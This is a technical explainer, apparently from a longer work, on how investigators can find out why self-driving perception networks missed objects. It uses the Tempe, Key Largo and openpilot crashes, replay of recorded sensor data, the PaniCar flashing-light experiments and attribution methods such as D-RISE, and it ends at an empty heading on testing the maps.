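Someone has to draw the true box, so the investigator needs an image from the right moment. The Philadelphia Ford saved a small image that shows a car, and a person could draw a box on it. But the module saved no candidate boxes to compare with the drawn one, so the tests could not start.

Objectness scores may partly substitute for the true box. Faster R-CNN picks its candidates with a small network that gives each region an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the region contains an object without identifying it. Every object that the detector later classified as background had passed this filter. Miller and colleagues suggest treating a region with high objectness and no final detection as a warning of a possible miss. In a crash record, such a region in the car's path would be evidence for case A but would not prove it, since the filter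 passes 1,000 regions per image and most of them contain nothing of interest.

Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet are also old designs, and Miller and colleagues left newer ones to future work. Three newer kinds of network would each need different tests.

Transformer detectors usually start with a few hundred learned "queries" instead of a dense grid of boxes. Each query produces one box and one set of scores. Training discourages two queries from reporting the same object, so many of these detectors have no step that deletes duplicates and cannot lose the truck to suppression in its original form. "No proposal" would mean that no query's box ended up on the truck. But the queries exchange information at every layer, so one query's box may move off the truck because another query appeared to be detecting it, which makes the loss harder to assign to a single component.

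Bird's-eye-view networks combine images from several cameras into a map of the road from above and place objects on it in metres. The true box then has to come from a survey of the scene or from another sensor. The 0.5 rule also becomes severe. If the network places a 4.5 m car 1.5 m too far away, the two boxes share 3 m out of a total of 6 m, an IoU of exactly 0.5. Any larger error in distance counts as a miss, even though the detection would still have justified braking. An investigator would do better to set a limit on the distance between the centres of the boxes.

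Occupancy networks divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate the chance that something fills each one. They need no bounding boxes, and they can mark a trailer as solid without recognising it as a truck. An investigator mainly has to check whether the cells that the trailer filled scored above the threshold, which is easier than checking for all five faults, provided somebody stored the cell values.

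### Tempe: one pedestrian under changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the car to drive itself on mapped routes while an employee behind the wheel watched the road. The employee had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

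The car recorded how its software interpreted the sensor data on the woman, from first detection to impact. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data and a playback of the sensor information, which the NTSB used to build this timeline.

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
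| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
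| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane; an alert sounds |

An EDR would have shown a car that hardly slowed before hitting a pedestrian, much like the cars in Williston and San Antonio. The software's own record rules out a missed detection in the ordinary sense, because it shows the woman on the list of objects from more than 100 m away until the impact.

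The changing labels disrupted the tracking. Whenever the label changed, Uber's software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and used a typical goal for the new label instead. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as standing still. The software therefore always predicted that the woman would stay still or travel along the road, never that she would walk across it. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after it had labelled the person a pedestrian continuously for long enough to measure the movement.

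The car had room to stop. The NTSB puts it 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds before the crash. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.5 mph stops in about 42 m. The Volvo was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.3 seconds before the crash. At that moment the software labeled the object "bicycle" and predicted a path along the next lane, so it predicted no collision to brake for.

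The Volvo was about 22 m from the woman when the software placed her in its path, and a second rule then took effect. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the employee took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit the woman at 39 mph. Full braking over those 22 m might have brought the impact speed below 20 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. But Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have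 made little difference.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber could make both fixes without knowing why the labels had changed.

The timeline doesn't settle that question. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This explains the poor path predictions better than it explains the labels. The NTSB also describes how the software handled people it had labelled pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it must have been able to apply that label there. Perhaps a rule written into the software made the label less likely away from crosswalks, or perhaps a person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side,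 gave the lidar a shape that resembled several classes and matched none of them well. Both possibilities fit the timeline, but neither explains why the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second.

The class scores would help with this, but the timeline gives only the winning label. If "vehicle" and "other" were nearly tied, small changes in the lidar data could have switched the label back and forth, and some smoothing over time would have steadied it. If the scores swung from one extreme to the other, something more unusual was wrong.

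The cameras may have contributed little. In recordings from two forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, and none of the labels in the timeline comes from a camera. In that case, the system would have classified her mostly by her shape in the lidar data, though the NTSB doesn't draw this conclusion.

A simulation by Volvo has a similar gap, because it assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during Uber's tests. Volvo estimated that, with it on, the SUV would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This result supports the factory system's braking rules, but it doesn't show whether the system's detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle in the dark.

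The Tempe crash also shows a limit of the tests that Miller and colleagues devised, which is that they judge one image at a time. They would return "wrong class" for many of these moments, which looks almost harmless if any label is enough to make a car brake. But the changes in label did the harm, because Uber's software discarded the object's tracking history each time the label changed. Even a constant label of "bicycle" might have been safer, since the software could then have measured the object's sideways movement.

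### Key Largo: what the Tesla had detected

In the Key Largo crash of 2019, the driver dropped his phone, reached for it and ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) strengthens the plaintiffs' account of what the car detected. It lists facts that the two sides did not materially dispute, except where it notes otherwise. According to that list, the car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes.

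The evidence came from the recovered collision snapshot. Tesla had failed to find it through negligence, not deliberately, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The plaintiffs' experts used the snapshot to make an "augmented video", which overlays the camera footage with what the car's systems were detecting and commanding. Tesla also produces videos of this kind. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, identified a stop sign 61.16 m ahead, a pedestrian and a minivan in the video. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly showed the jury clips in which the system marked the Tahoe and a pedestrian standing nearby. The sanctions order does not make clear whether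 the overlays show detections that the car stored at the time or come from running the images through the software again, which would be weaker evidence of what the car had computed on the road.

Either way, this is much more information than the Williston log contained. If the overlays are accurate, the detector proposed a box for the Tahoe and gave the box a high enough score to report it. That excludes cases A and B, at least for the frames in the video.

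The timing of the detection is less clear, because the summary-judgment order gives a distance for the stop sign but not for the Tahoe. In their motion for sanctions, the plaintiffs contended that the log would prove the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet (107 m), or 3.9 seconds away at 62 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops from that speed in about 55 m. If the plaintiffs were right, the car had time to brake, but the radar may have detected the Tahoe well before the system determined that it was in the way.

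The detector found the object, so the failure came later in the system. It could still have happened within perception, which also includes working out where an object is, whether it lies in the car's path and how far to trust the detection. At least four explanations remain.

| Why the car did not brake | Part of the system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's foot on the accelerator disabled emergency braking | Decision rules | The two sides disputed it |
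| The emergency braking was not designed for a T-junction | Decision rules | A Tesla representative reportedly said so |
| The system detected the Tahoe but did not trust the detection | Perception and fusion | The plaintiffs' own expert cited the Tahoe's orientation, visual noise and lighting |
| The system did not place the Tahoe in the car's path | Between perception and planning | The same expert cited a lack of free-space and lane information |

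The accelerator is the simplest explanation, and Tesla relied on it. The driver had pressed the pedal to go faster than the 45 mph limit that the cruise control applied on that road. A message 66 seconds before the crash told him that the cruise control would not brake. The car shows this message after six seconds of override, so he must have been pressing the pedal for about 72 seconds. That is close to the 75 seconds that Tesla's reconstruction expert gave the jury, according to *Tesla Expert Says Autopilot Was Overridden Before Fatal Crash* (Bolado, 2025). The District Court's summary-judgment order says both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged with the pedal pressed to 20% and that the driver never pressed it further. They disagreed on whether the override, besides stopping the cruise control from braking, also switched off the emergency braking, which could otherwise operate at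 up to 90 mph.

The evidence for a perception failure comes from Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash-reconstruction expert. He argued that the car should have warned the driver or braked, but a footnote in the order records that he also admitted the likely reasons it did neither: the orientation of the Tahoe, visual noise, lighting, missing information about free space and lanes, and the Tesla's speed. Orientation, noise and lighting affect how well a vision system recognises objects. They would matter little if the system had recognised the Tahoe with full confidence and then followed a rule to ignore it. On Moore's account, the Tahoe resembles the Elantra in Philadelphia, which appeared in the Ford's log with a confidence of zero.

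His mention of lanes suggests a different problem. When a road ends at a T-junction, there is no lane ahead for an obstacle to be in. The Tesla had detected the end of the drivable space, and the Tahoe was parked beyond it. A system that brakes only for objects in its predicted lane could locate a vehicle there correctly and still not classify it as a threat.

The radar complicates both accounts. The District Court's order quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying in September 2016 that the radar should make a car brake for something dense in its path even if the vision system did not recognise it. If the 2019 software worked that way and the radar had detected the Tahoe from 350 feet, uncertainty in the vision system's output should not have prevented braking. But a public statement from more than two years earlier is weak evidence of how the software in this car combined data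 from its sensors.

Even this record leaves an event unexplained. About 1.65 seconds and 46 m before the collision, Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert. Both sides accepted that this happened and that the car provided no reason for it. The software may have reacted to the end of the road, the Tahoe or a loss of lane markings. An entry with a reason code would have identified the cause without anyone having to look inside a neural network.

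The jury did not have to choose among these explanations, because Florida law let the plaintiffs prove a design defect by showing that the car did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Cummings could therefore testify that the car had detected obstacles and failed to respond, even though she could not say how the decision-making should have worked and said that Tesla's engineers should answer such questions. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, although Tesla had argued that no technology on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

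## Replaying the crash images through the same software

The detections in the augmented video from Key Largo may have come from replay, which means running recorded sensor data through the same software again. Unlike a stored detection, replay lets an investigator test what caused a miss. Once the miss recurs on a test bench, the investigator can change the scene and run it again to find out whether flashing lights, darkness or a pale trailer triggered the miss.

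### What the investigator has to recover

A network's output depends on everything that enters it, so the video alone is not enough. A replay needs five things.

1. **Frames.** These are the images from every camera the network used, as the network received them, with the time of each.
2. **Software.** This means the exact version, including the weights, the thresholds and the settings on that car.
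3. **Calibration.** The software uses each camera's lens and mounting angle to work out where a pixel lies on the road. For a camera 1.4 m above the ground that judges distance this way, an error of one degree in the angle moves a truck from 50 m away to 31 m or 133 m.
4. **Timing.** Frames, radar data and speed readings reach the software in a certain order and with certain delays.
5. **Memory.** Many networks carry information over from earlier frames. A recording for Tesla's current network may have to start 30 seconds before the miss.

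The investigator then replays the recording unchanged and compares the outputs with the log. Changing anything is pointless until the replay reproduces the logged outputs.

If someone had the Williston images and replayed them without detecting a truck, the result would match the log, which contains no truck either. But a replay of black frames would also match, so the agreement wouldn't confirm that the replay was accurate. A convincing replay would have to start early enough to reproduce the last lead vehicle in the log, and only then detect nothing.

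The Philadelphia log would be a better check, because a broken replay would be unlikely to reproduce its sequence of moving vehicle, no vehicle and stationary vehicle by chance. But the Ford's six tiny images are far too few to run this check.

### How a replay goes wrong

Each missing item distorts the result differently, and an investigator can recognise most of these distortions by comparing the replay with a reasonably full log.

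| Defect | Effect on the replay | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video | Faint edges disappear and false ones appear | Scores differ from the log for many objects, usually most for small and distant ones |
| Dropped frames | Objects seem to jump, which upsets tracks and speed estimates | Tracks break where the log has none broken |
| Updated software | The new network may find what the old one missed | Version numbers differ, and the replay reports objects absent from the log |
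| Wrong calibration | Objects land at the wrong distance or in the wrong lane | Positions shift in the same direction for every object |
| Missing earlier frames | The network starts with an empty memory | Outputs disagree at first and then approach the log |
| Different hardware | Rounding changes the scores slightly | Nearly everything agrees, but objects near the threshold appear or vanish |

Updated software is the most misleading of these, because the manufacturer may have fixed the weakness under investigation. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla updated Autopilot online in the autumn of 2021 to improve its detection of emergency lights in poor light. Anyone who replayed images from an older night-time crash on the new version might see it detect a fire engine and wrongly conclude that the old version had detected it too. When NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor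 visibility in October 2024, it set out to assess Tesla's later changes to the system as well as the crashes.

Different hardware can produce different results because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A network performs billions of such sums, and a car's chip may order them differently from a desktop computer's, or keep fewer digits to save time. The difference can determine whether the software detects a truck that scores 0.299 when the threshold is 0.30, though it seldom matters for one that scores 0.90.

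The damage from compression is harder to judge because the log may not contain enough scores to show it. Investigators can measure it separately by recording new, uncompressed video with the same type of camera, compressing a copy and running both versions through the network. Compression is a particular problem for images of a pale trailer against a bright sky, since it tends to discard faint contrasts first.

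Some disagreement may be a genuine finding. If small changes to the recording move the truck's score between 0.28 and 0.32, the car was close to detecting the truck, and chance may have determined whether it did.

### What a controlled change proves

Suppose the network misses the fire engine again on replay, but detects it when the investigator edits the video so that the engine's lights stay steady and nothing else changes. This shows that, for this network and these frames, removing the flashing was enough to turn the miss into a detection, which no log in the preceding cases could show. Flashing may not have been the only factor, since a brighter sky or a different parking angle might also have led the network to detect the engine.

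Editing can also change the result, because software that repaints the lights alters the surrounding pixels, and a network may respond to those changes. To check for this, the investigator can use the same tool to repaint the lights as flashing. If the miss disappears in this control edit too, the tool was responsible.

Changing one condition at a time can mislead investigators when two conditions act together. If the network fails only when it is dark and the lights are flashing, removing either condition restores the detection, so two investigators who each tried a different change would name different triggers. Testing all four combinations, with flashing and steady lights in both dark and bright scenes, avoids this.

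### A worked example with a fire engine

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator makes 200 variants of one crash recording, each with slightly different brightness, camera angle and fire engine position. She runs each variant through the software twice, once with the fire engine's lights flashing and once with them steady. A run counts as a detection only if the software reports the engine while the car can still stop.

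| Lights | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing | 12 | 188 |
| Steady | 150 | 50 |

The detection rate rises from 6% under flashing lights to 75% under steady ones. Each variant ran under both conditions, and at most 12 of the 150 variants detected under steady lights can also have been detected under flashing ones. Steady lights therefore reversed between 138 and 150 of the 188 misses, or 73% to 80%. At least 38 variants failed under both conditions, so the flashing cannot explain those failures.

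If the 200 variants were independent, the usual 95% margin on the difference of 69 percentage points would be about 7 points either way. But they share one fire engine, one road, one night and one camera. The standard correction for related samples is

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of variants, *ρ* is the correlation between the results of variants from the same scene, and *n*ₑ is the number of independent scenes that would carry as much information. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 200 variants are worth 2 scenes. Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, they are worth 18.

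The variants of the crash images give good support to the claim that flashing lights triggered the miss in this crash, because they show that the result does not depend on one chance arrangement of pixels. Supporting the broader claim that flashing lights make this car miss most fire engines would take recordings of many different fire engines, because the variants all show the same one.

### Emergency lights and object detectors

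The example resembles real experiments. Sixteen documented crashes of Teslas on Autopilot into parked emergency vehicles led researchers from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu to test how flashing lights affect object detectors. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) mounted red and blue lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They then ran the frames through four public detectors, including Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which Miller and colleagues had studied.

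With the lights off, the detectors steadily scored the car above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores swung widely, and three detectors' scores sometimes fell below 0.4. One detector, SSD, gave the Honda 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The swings also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone.

The lights always came on in the second half, so something else might have changed between the halves, but another experiment makes that unlikely. Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at a set of blue lights and found that they pulsed about 1.3 times a second. The detectors' scores for a car with those lights rose and fell at the same rate, and only while the lights were on. A passing cloud or a drifting camera would not produce that rhythm.

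Detection scores varied considerably with the type of light. In tests of 14 flashing patterns, Faster R-CNN's scores for the car dropped little with the blue lights and stayed above 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With the red and blue set, about a fifth of the scores were below 0.4. A crash report that records only that emergency lights were flashing is therefore too vague, because a replay needs the actual pattern.

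Feldman and colleagues added three public trackers to Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the detections lost in these brief dips. This is weaker evidence about production cars, since a manufacturer could build a tracker that keeps an object for a second after its last detection. That is longer than a full cycle of the lights, which lasts about 0.77 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 24 m during one cycle.

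Flashing lights made the detection scores unstable only in the dark. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away with its lights flashing, ten times as daylight faded, then repeated the series with the lights off. The scores stayed high if there was good light or if the lights were off, so changing one condition at a time gives two different answers about the cause. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in complete darkness. The detector weakened in this test, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would still have reported the Fiesta every time.

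Feldman and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness, which gives some evidence about whether training had caused it. They painted artificial emergency lights onto about 27,500 night-time pictures from a public driving collection, trained the detectors further on the whole collection and tested them on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. Faster R-CNN's average score for the vehicles rose from 0.63 to 0.80. That fits the idea that it had seen too few flashing lights in training, but it had originally been trained on everyday photographs, and the extra training also gave it its first large set of road scenes. The comparison doesn't include further training on the same driving pictures without the painted lights, which would have separated the two effects. SSD's average fell from 0.49 to 0.40 after the same extra training, so adding pictures of the trigger doesn't reliably fix the weakness.

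None of this explains a particular Tesla crash, because Feldman and colleagues had Tesla's camera but not its detector. They also point out that an explanation would have to account for the radar in the crashed cars. The Tesla camera's 30-second clip holds about 1,080 frames but shows only one Honda, so the frames have the same limit as the variants in the worked example. Still, NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". When investigating a night-time crash into a fire engine, the lights are now an obvious thing to vary first.

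### Fog, low sun and the distance that remains

A detection can also come too late to be of use, as in Culver City. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on a test that takes account of this. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, asked whether five public detectors could find a stop sign while a car still had room to stop. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

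*d* = *sr* / 3.6 + *s*² / 250*f*

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt. Rain thus doubles the distance at which the detector has to succeed, while the sign at that distance covers only a quarter as many pixels.

Most of the images came from CARLA, a driving simulator in which the researchers could set the fog, the height of the sun and objects that partly hid the sign. Poor light, from fog or a low sun, hurt detection most. Partly hiding the sign made the detectors disagree more, and performance dropped further when the weather was also bad. All these effects grew with distance. Vassilev and colleagues compared the results only qualitatively with footage from a test vehicle.

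The test measures the average score of the five detectors and the spread between them. A wide spread marks a difficult scene, but an investigator can't use it to learn why one particular network failed, and a car has only its own network. The method also sets any individual score below 0.20 to zero. That is reasonable for a general measure of safety, but in a crash replay it would erase the difference between a truck that scored 0.19 and one for which the detector had no candidate.

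### Searching for the responsible part automatically

An investigator could automate part of this work. A program would take a recorded run, replace one component's output with the correct value, rerun everything after that component and check whether the car now avoids the collision. For the Tempe crash, it might keep the woman's label fixed at "bicycle" and leave the rest of Uber's software unchanged. If the car then avoids her, the changing labels contributed to the collision.

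Recorded images don't change when the software drives the car differently. Once the corrected software brakes, the real camera would be further back than it was in the recording, so every later frame shows the wrong view. Replaying fixed images can therefore test whether the software detects an object and requests braking, but testing what happens next requires a simulator that generates new images or supplies the perception output directly.

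Researchers have used simulators to work forward from a known fault to its consequences. For *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they corrupted the information that perception passed to the driving software, using six kinds of error. Missed detections, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, brought the cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions.

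These simulations show that a missed vehicle can matter and let researchers compare that error with others. They are not designed to show what caused the miss, because they introduce the error after perception has finished. Working backwards from a crash is harder because several internal faults can produce the same miss. Success rates for automated searches also need careful interpretation. Researchers can score a search tool in a simulator because they planted the fault, but after a real crash they have no known answer to check against. A network may also miss a simulated truck because of the way the simulator draws it.

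### Could an outsider replay an openpilot crash?

For most cars, only the manufacturer has the images, the weights and the software to run them. The NTSB and NHTSA can ask for its help, and plaintiffs can seek a court order, as in Key Largo. University researchers generally have to use public detectors instead. An exception is openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that runs on a windscreen-mounted device sold by comma.ai. Once connected to an ordinary car, the device steers and, on many models, controls the speed.

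NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot on 21 September 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that it covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane, which killed three people and injured 11. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This leaves open whether any failure was in detection or in response, and replaying the crash images through the same software could help to answer that.

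The published openpilot software provides much of what a replay needs. The *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* reports that the public repository contains the trained weights and the code that runs them. The recordings are also unusually full. *Logging*, a page of comma's documentation, describes a full log of every message that openpilot's programs send one another, and separate video from the road, wide-angle and driver cameras. Those messages include the driving network's output, with its estimate of any vehicle ahead and the probability it gave that vehicle. An investigator could therefore tell whether the network gave a car a low probability or detected it and the rest of the software ignored it.

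Comma also publishes replay tools, but not all of them rerun the software. The tool in *Replay driving data* resends the logged messages, so it plays back old outputs without running the network. *Process replay* describes rerunning individual programs on a recorded segment and comparing the results with a reference. Its list of programs includes radar and planning but not the driving network. Other test code covers some of what is missing. Qodo's *Validating Process Replay Testing in OpenPilot* describes comparisons that allow small numerical differences. Qodo also reproduces a test that regenerates a segment from its log and stored video.

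| What the replay needs | What openpilot provides | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Full-resolution compressed video of the road | The network ran on the images before compression |
| Software and weights | Public code and trained weights | The owner may have installed a modified version |
| Calibration and timing | Messages in the full log | The log may not preserve their exact order |
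| Earlier frames | Recording from ignition onwards, in one-minute files | The file before the crash may be missing |
| Outputs for comparison | The network's output in the full log | The smaller log keeps only a sample of messages |

Openpilot also makes smaller copies of the log and video for slow internet connections and permanent storage. If the crash destroys the device and comma has received only these copies, the investigator has low-resolution images and an incomplete log, which make the baseline check much weaker. The *openpilot Documentation* states that the software uploads driving data by default but that users can turn this off. Viewing private drives requires a login, so an outsider needs the cooperation of the owner or comma, or a court order.

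A competent outsider with the full files from a car running an official release could rerun the network, check the result against the log and test changes to the scene. This would help explain what triggered a miss, but not why training had left the weakness, because the repository lacks comma's code for training the network with simulated driving.

In the best-documented of the five crashes, in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, the Toyota's device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified, so Comma's official weights may not be the ones that processed the crash images.

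A missed detection is only one possible explanation for the crash. IT之家 cites comma's own warnings that vehicles stopped in the lane can impair openpilot's cruise control and that the software deliberately limits how hard it brakes. The network might therefore have detected the police car and the software might still have braked too gently. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026) points out that on some models openpilot only steers while the factory cruise control handles the braking, and that a device that was powered on may not have been in control at all. An investigator would have to determine from the log which system was controlling the Toyota's speed, and then find the exact copy of FrogPilot on the device, before a test with the police car's lights switched off could help explain the crash.

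## Looking inside the network for a reason

An investigator may have the original images, the exact weights and a replay in which the network misses the same truck every time. She can then read every number the network computed when it missed the truck, but she still lacks an explanation of those numbers that is short enough for a person to follow and check.

Attribution methods try to explain a network's output by tracing it to parts of the input, internal units or training data. Researchers designed most of them to explain something the network reported, such as a dog in a photograph. A missed truck is harder to explain because the network produced no output for it.

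### Choosing what to explain

Most attribution methods work backwards from a number the network produced. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) point out in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that when a detector misses an object, a gradient method has "no starting point to propagate from". This is true if only the detector's final list of detections is available. An investigator with access to the detector's internals can usually start from the scores of the candidates it rejected.

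She still has to choose which number to explain. In the earlier example of a truck mistaken for background, the best box overlapped the truck by 0.82, but its "truck" score was 0.22 and the threshold was 0.30. Explaining the 0.22 would show what raised the "truck" score. Explaining the gap between the "background" and "truck" scores comes closer to showing why the detector rejected the box. The two explanations may differ, since the cab might account for most of the 0.22 while the blank side of the trailer accounts for most of the background's lead. If no candidate box lies on the truck, she can draw the true box herself and ask which parts of the image support a detection there. An end-to-end network may have no "truck" score at all, so she would have to explain a driving output, such as the planned acceleration.

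All of these are reasonable targets, but they can produce different explanations of the same miss, so an explanation means little unless the reader knows its target.

### Gradient maps

The simplest method asks how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For an image *x* and a score *S*, the map is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S* / ∂*x*

The program runs the network forward to get the score *S*, then works back through the layers as in training, but continues to the pixels and doesn't change the weights. The map is brightest where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most. This is relevant to what in the scene triggered the loss, but a pixel can be responsible for the score even if small changes to it have no effect. Suppose the score rises with the visible length of a trailer's edge and levels off after one metre. If two metres are visible, a slight change to the edge has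 no effect and the gradient is zero, although the score depends entirely on the edge.

Integrated gradients, a refinement, deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline image *x̄* to the real one:

*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*)) / ∂*x* d*α*

The values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. For a missed truck, they account for the 0.22 that the truck received, not the 0.08 by which it fell short, though negative values can show what lowered the score. The factor (*x* − *x̄*) also gives zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, an unlit trailer at night therefore gets almost no attribution, regardless of how the network processed it.

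A network can miss an object because something is absent from the image. *What is Missing?* (2026), a study of units that respond when something is absent, argues that standard attribution can reveal an inhibiting effect only for things present in the image. If the truck scored low because the camera recorded no edge between the trailer and the sky, the attribution map has no pixels to highlight as the cause.

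### Masking parts of the image

D-RISE, introduced by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the detector. It uses masks to hide random parts of the image thousands of times and records which parts have to be visible for a detection. The masks come from *RISE*, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), which explained networks that label whole images. D-RISE can also be applied to an object the detector missed, such as a truck.

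1. Draw a box around the truck and label it "truck".
2. Make 5,000 masks, each of which hides about half the cells of a coarse grid at random.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and find the candidate that best matches the drawn box.
4. Add up the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its best match.

Parts of the image that tend to be visible when the match is good end up bright. The match between the drawn box *t* and a candidate *j* is a product:

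*s*(*t*, *j*) = IoU(*t*, *j*) × cos(*P*ₜ, *P*ⱼ) × *O*ⱼ

*P* is the list of class scores, and the cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. *O* is the objectness score, which the method leaves out for detectors such as Faster R-CNN. The procedure took one to three minutes per image on a fast graphics card.

In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack but the map still highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such a case the detector had useful features and lost the object later, perhaps while deleting duplicates. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector may never have learned the features. Masking might therefore help identify which stage lost the object, as well as the trigger. But it is a weak guide to the stage, because the same straps could be highlighted if the object was lost to a low class score. Miller and colleagues devised tests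 that identify the stage directly from the candidates.

The formula also can't show when a mask makes the detector more likely to mistake an object for background. Suppose the best box scores 0.22 for "truck", 0.03 for "bus" and zero for other classes. The cosine is 0.99, so the match is 0.81. If a mask cuts both scores by three quarters, their proportions stay the same, so the match is still 0.81 and the map doesn't show the drop. An objectness score or a "background" entry in the list would correct this.

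Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, multiply the overlap by the class score itself, so the same mask would cut the match from 0.18 to 0.045. They also replace the random masks with a search that divides the image into about 100 patches, hides them all and restores them one at a time, each time choosing the patch that most improves the target detection. If the detector finds the missed object while some patches are still hidden, those patches were probably interfering. In one image, the interference seemed to come from a corkboard.

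They tested this on objects that Grounding DINO, a text-prompted detector, had missed. The table gives the share of these objects that the detector found when shown the patches each method chose. Grad-CAM and ODAM are gradient methods that work on a network's feature maps instead of the image's pixels.

| Method | Common objects | Rare objects |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Precision Search | 41% | 30% |
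| D-RISE | 27% | 19% |
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 5% |
| ODAM | 14% | 5% |

Even the best method failed on 59% of the common objects. It succeeded on 70% of common objects that the detector had found but labelled wrongly. *PhaseWin* (2026), which speeds up this kind of search, also treats undetected objects as the hardest failures to explain. It puts the full search at 10,100 detector runs per image, which would be a burden for a developer with thousands of errors to explain but not for an investigator studying one truck.

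The successes in this table may not depend on which regions were blanked out, because blanking out most of an image might itself help the detector. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026), a study of a network that searches radio telescope data for artificial signals, includes a control for this. It used Grad-CAM maps of signals the network had missed, and compared erasing the regions the maps ranked highest with erasing random regions. For two of three kinds of missed signal, erasing the highest-ranked regions raised the detection score more than erasing random ones, so the maps had located something that counted against detection. For the third kind, the difference was small enough to be chance. An investigator could run the same comparison on an image of a truck that a detector missed.

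### Testing the maps

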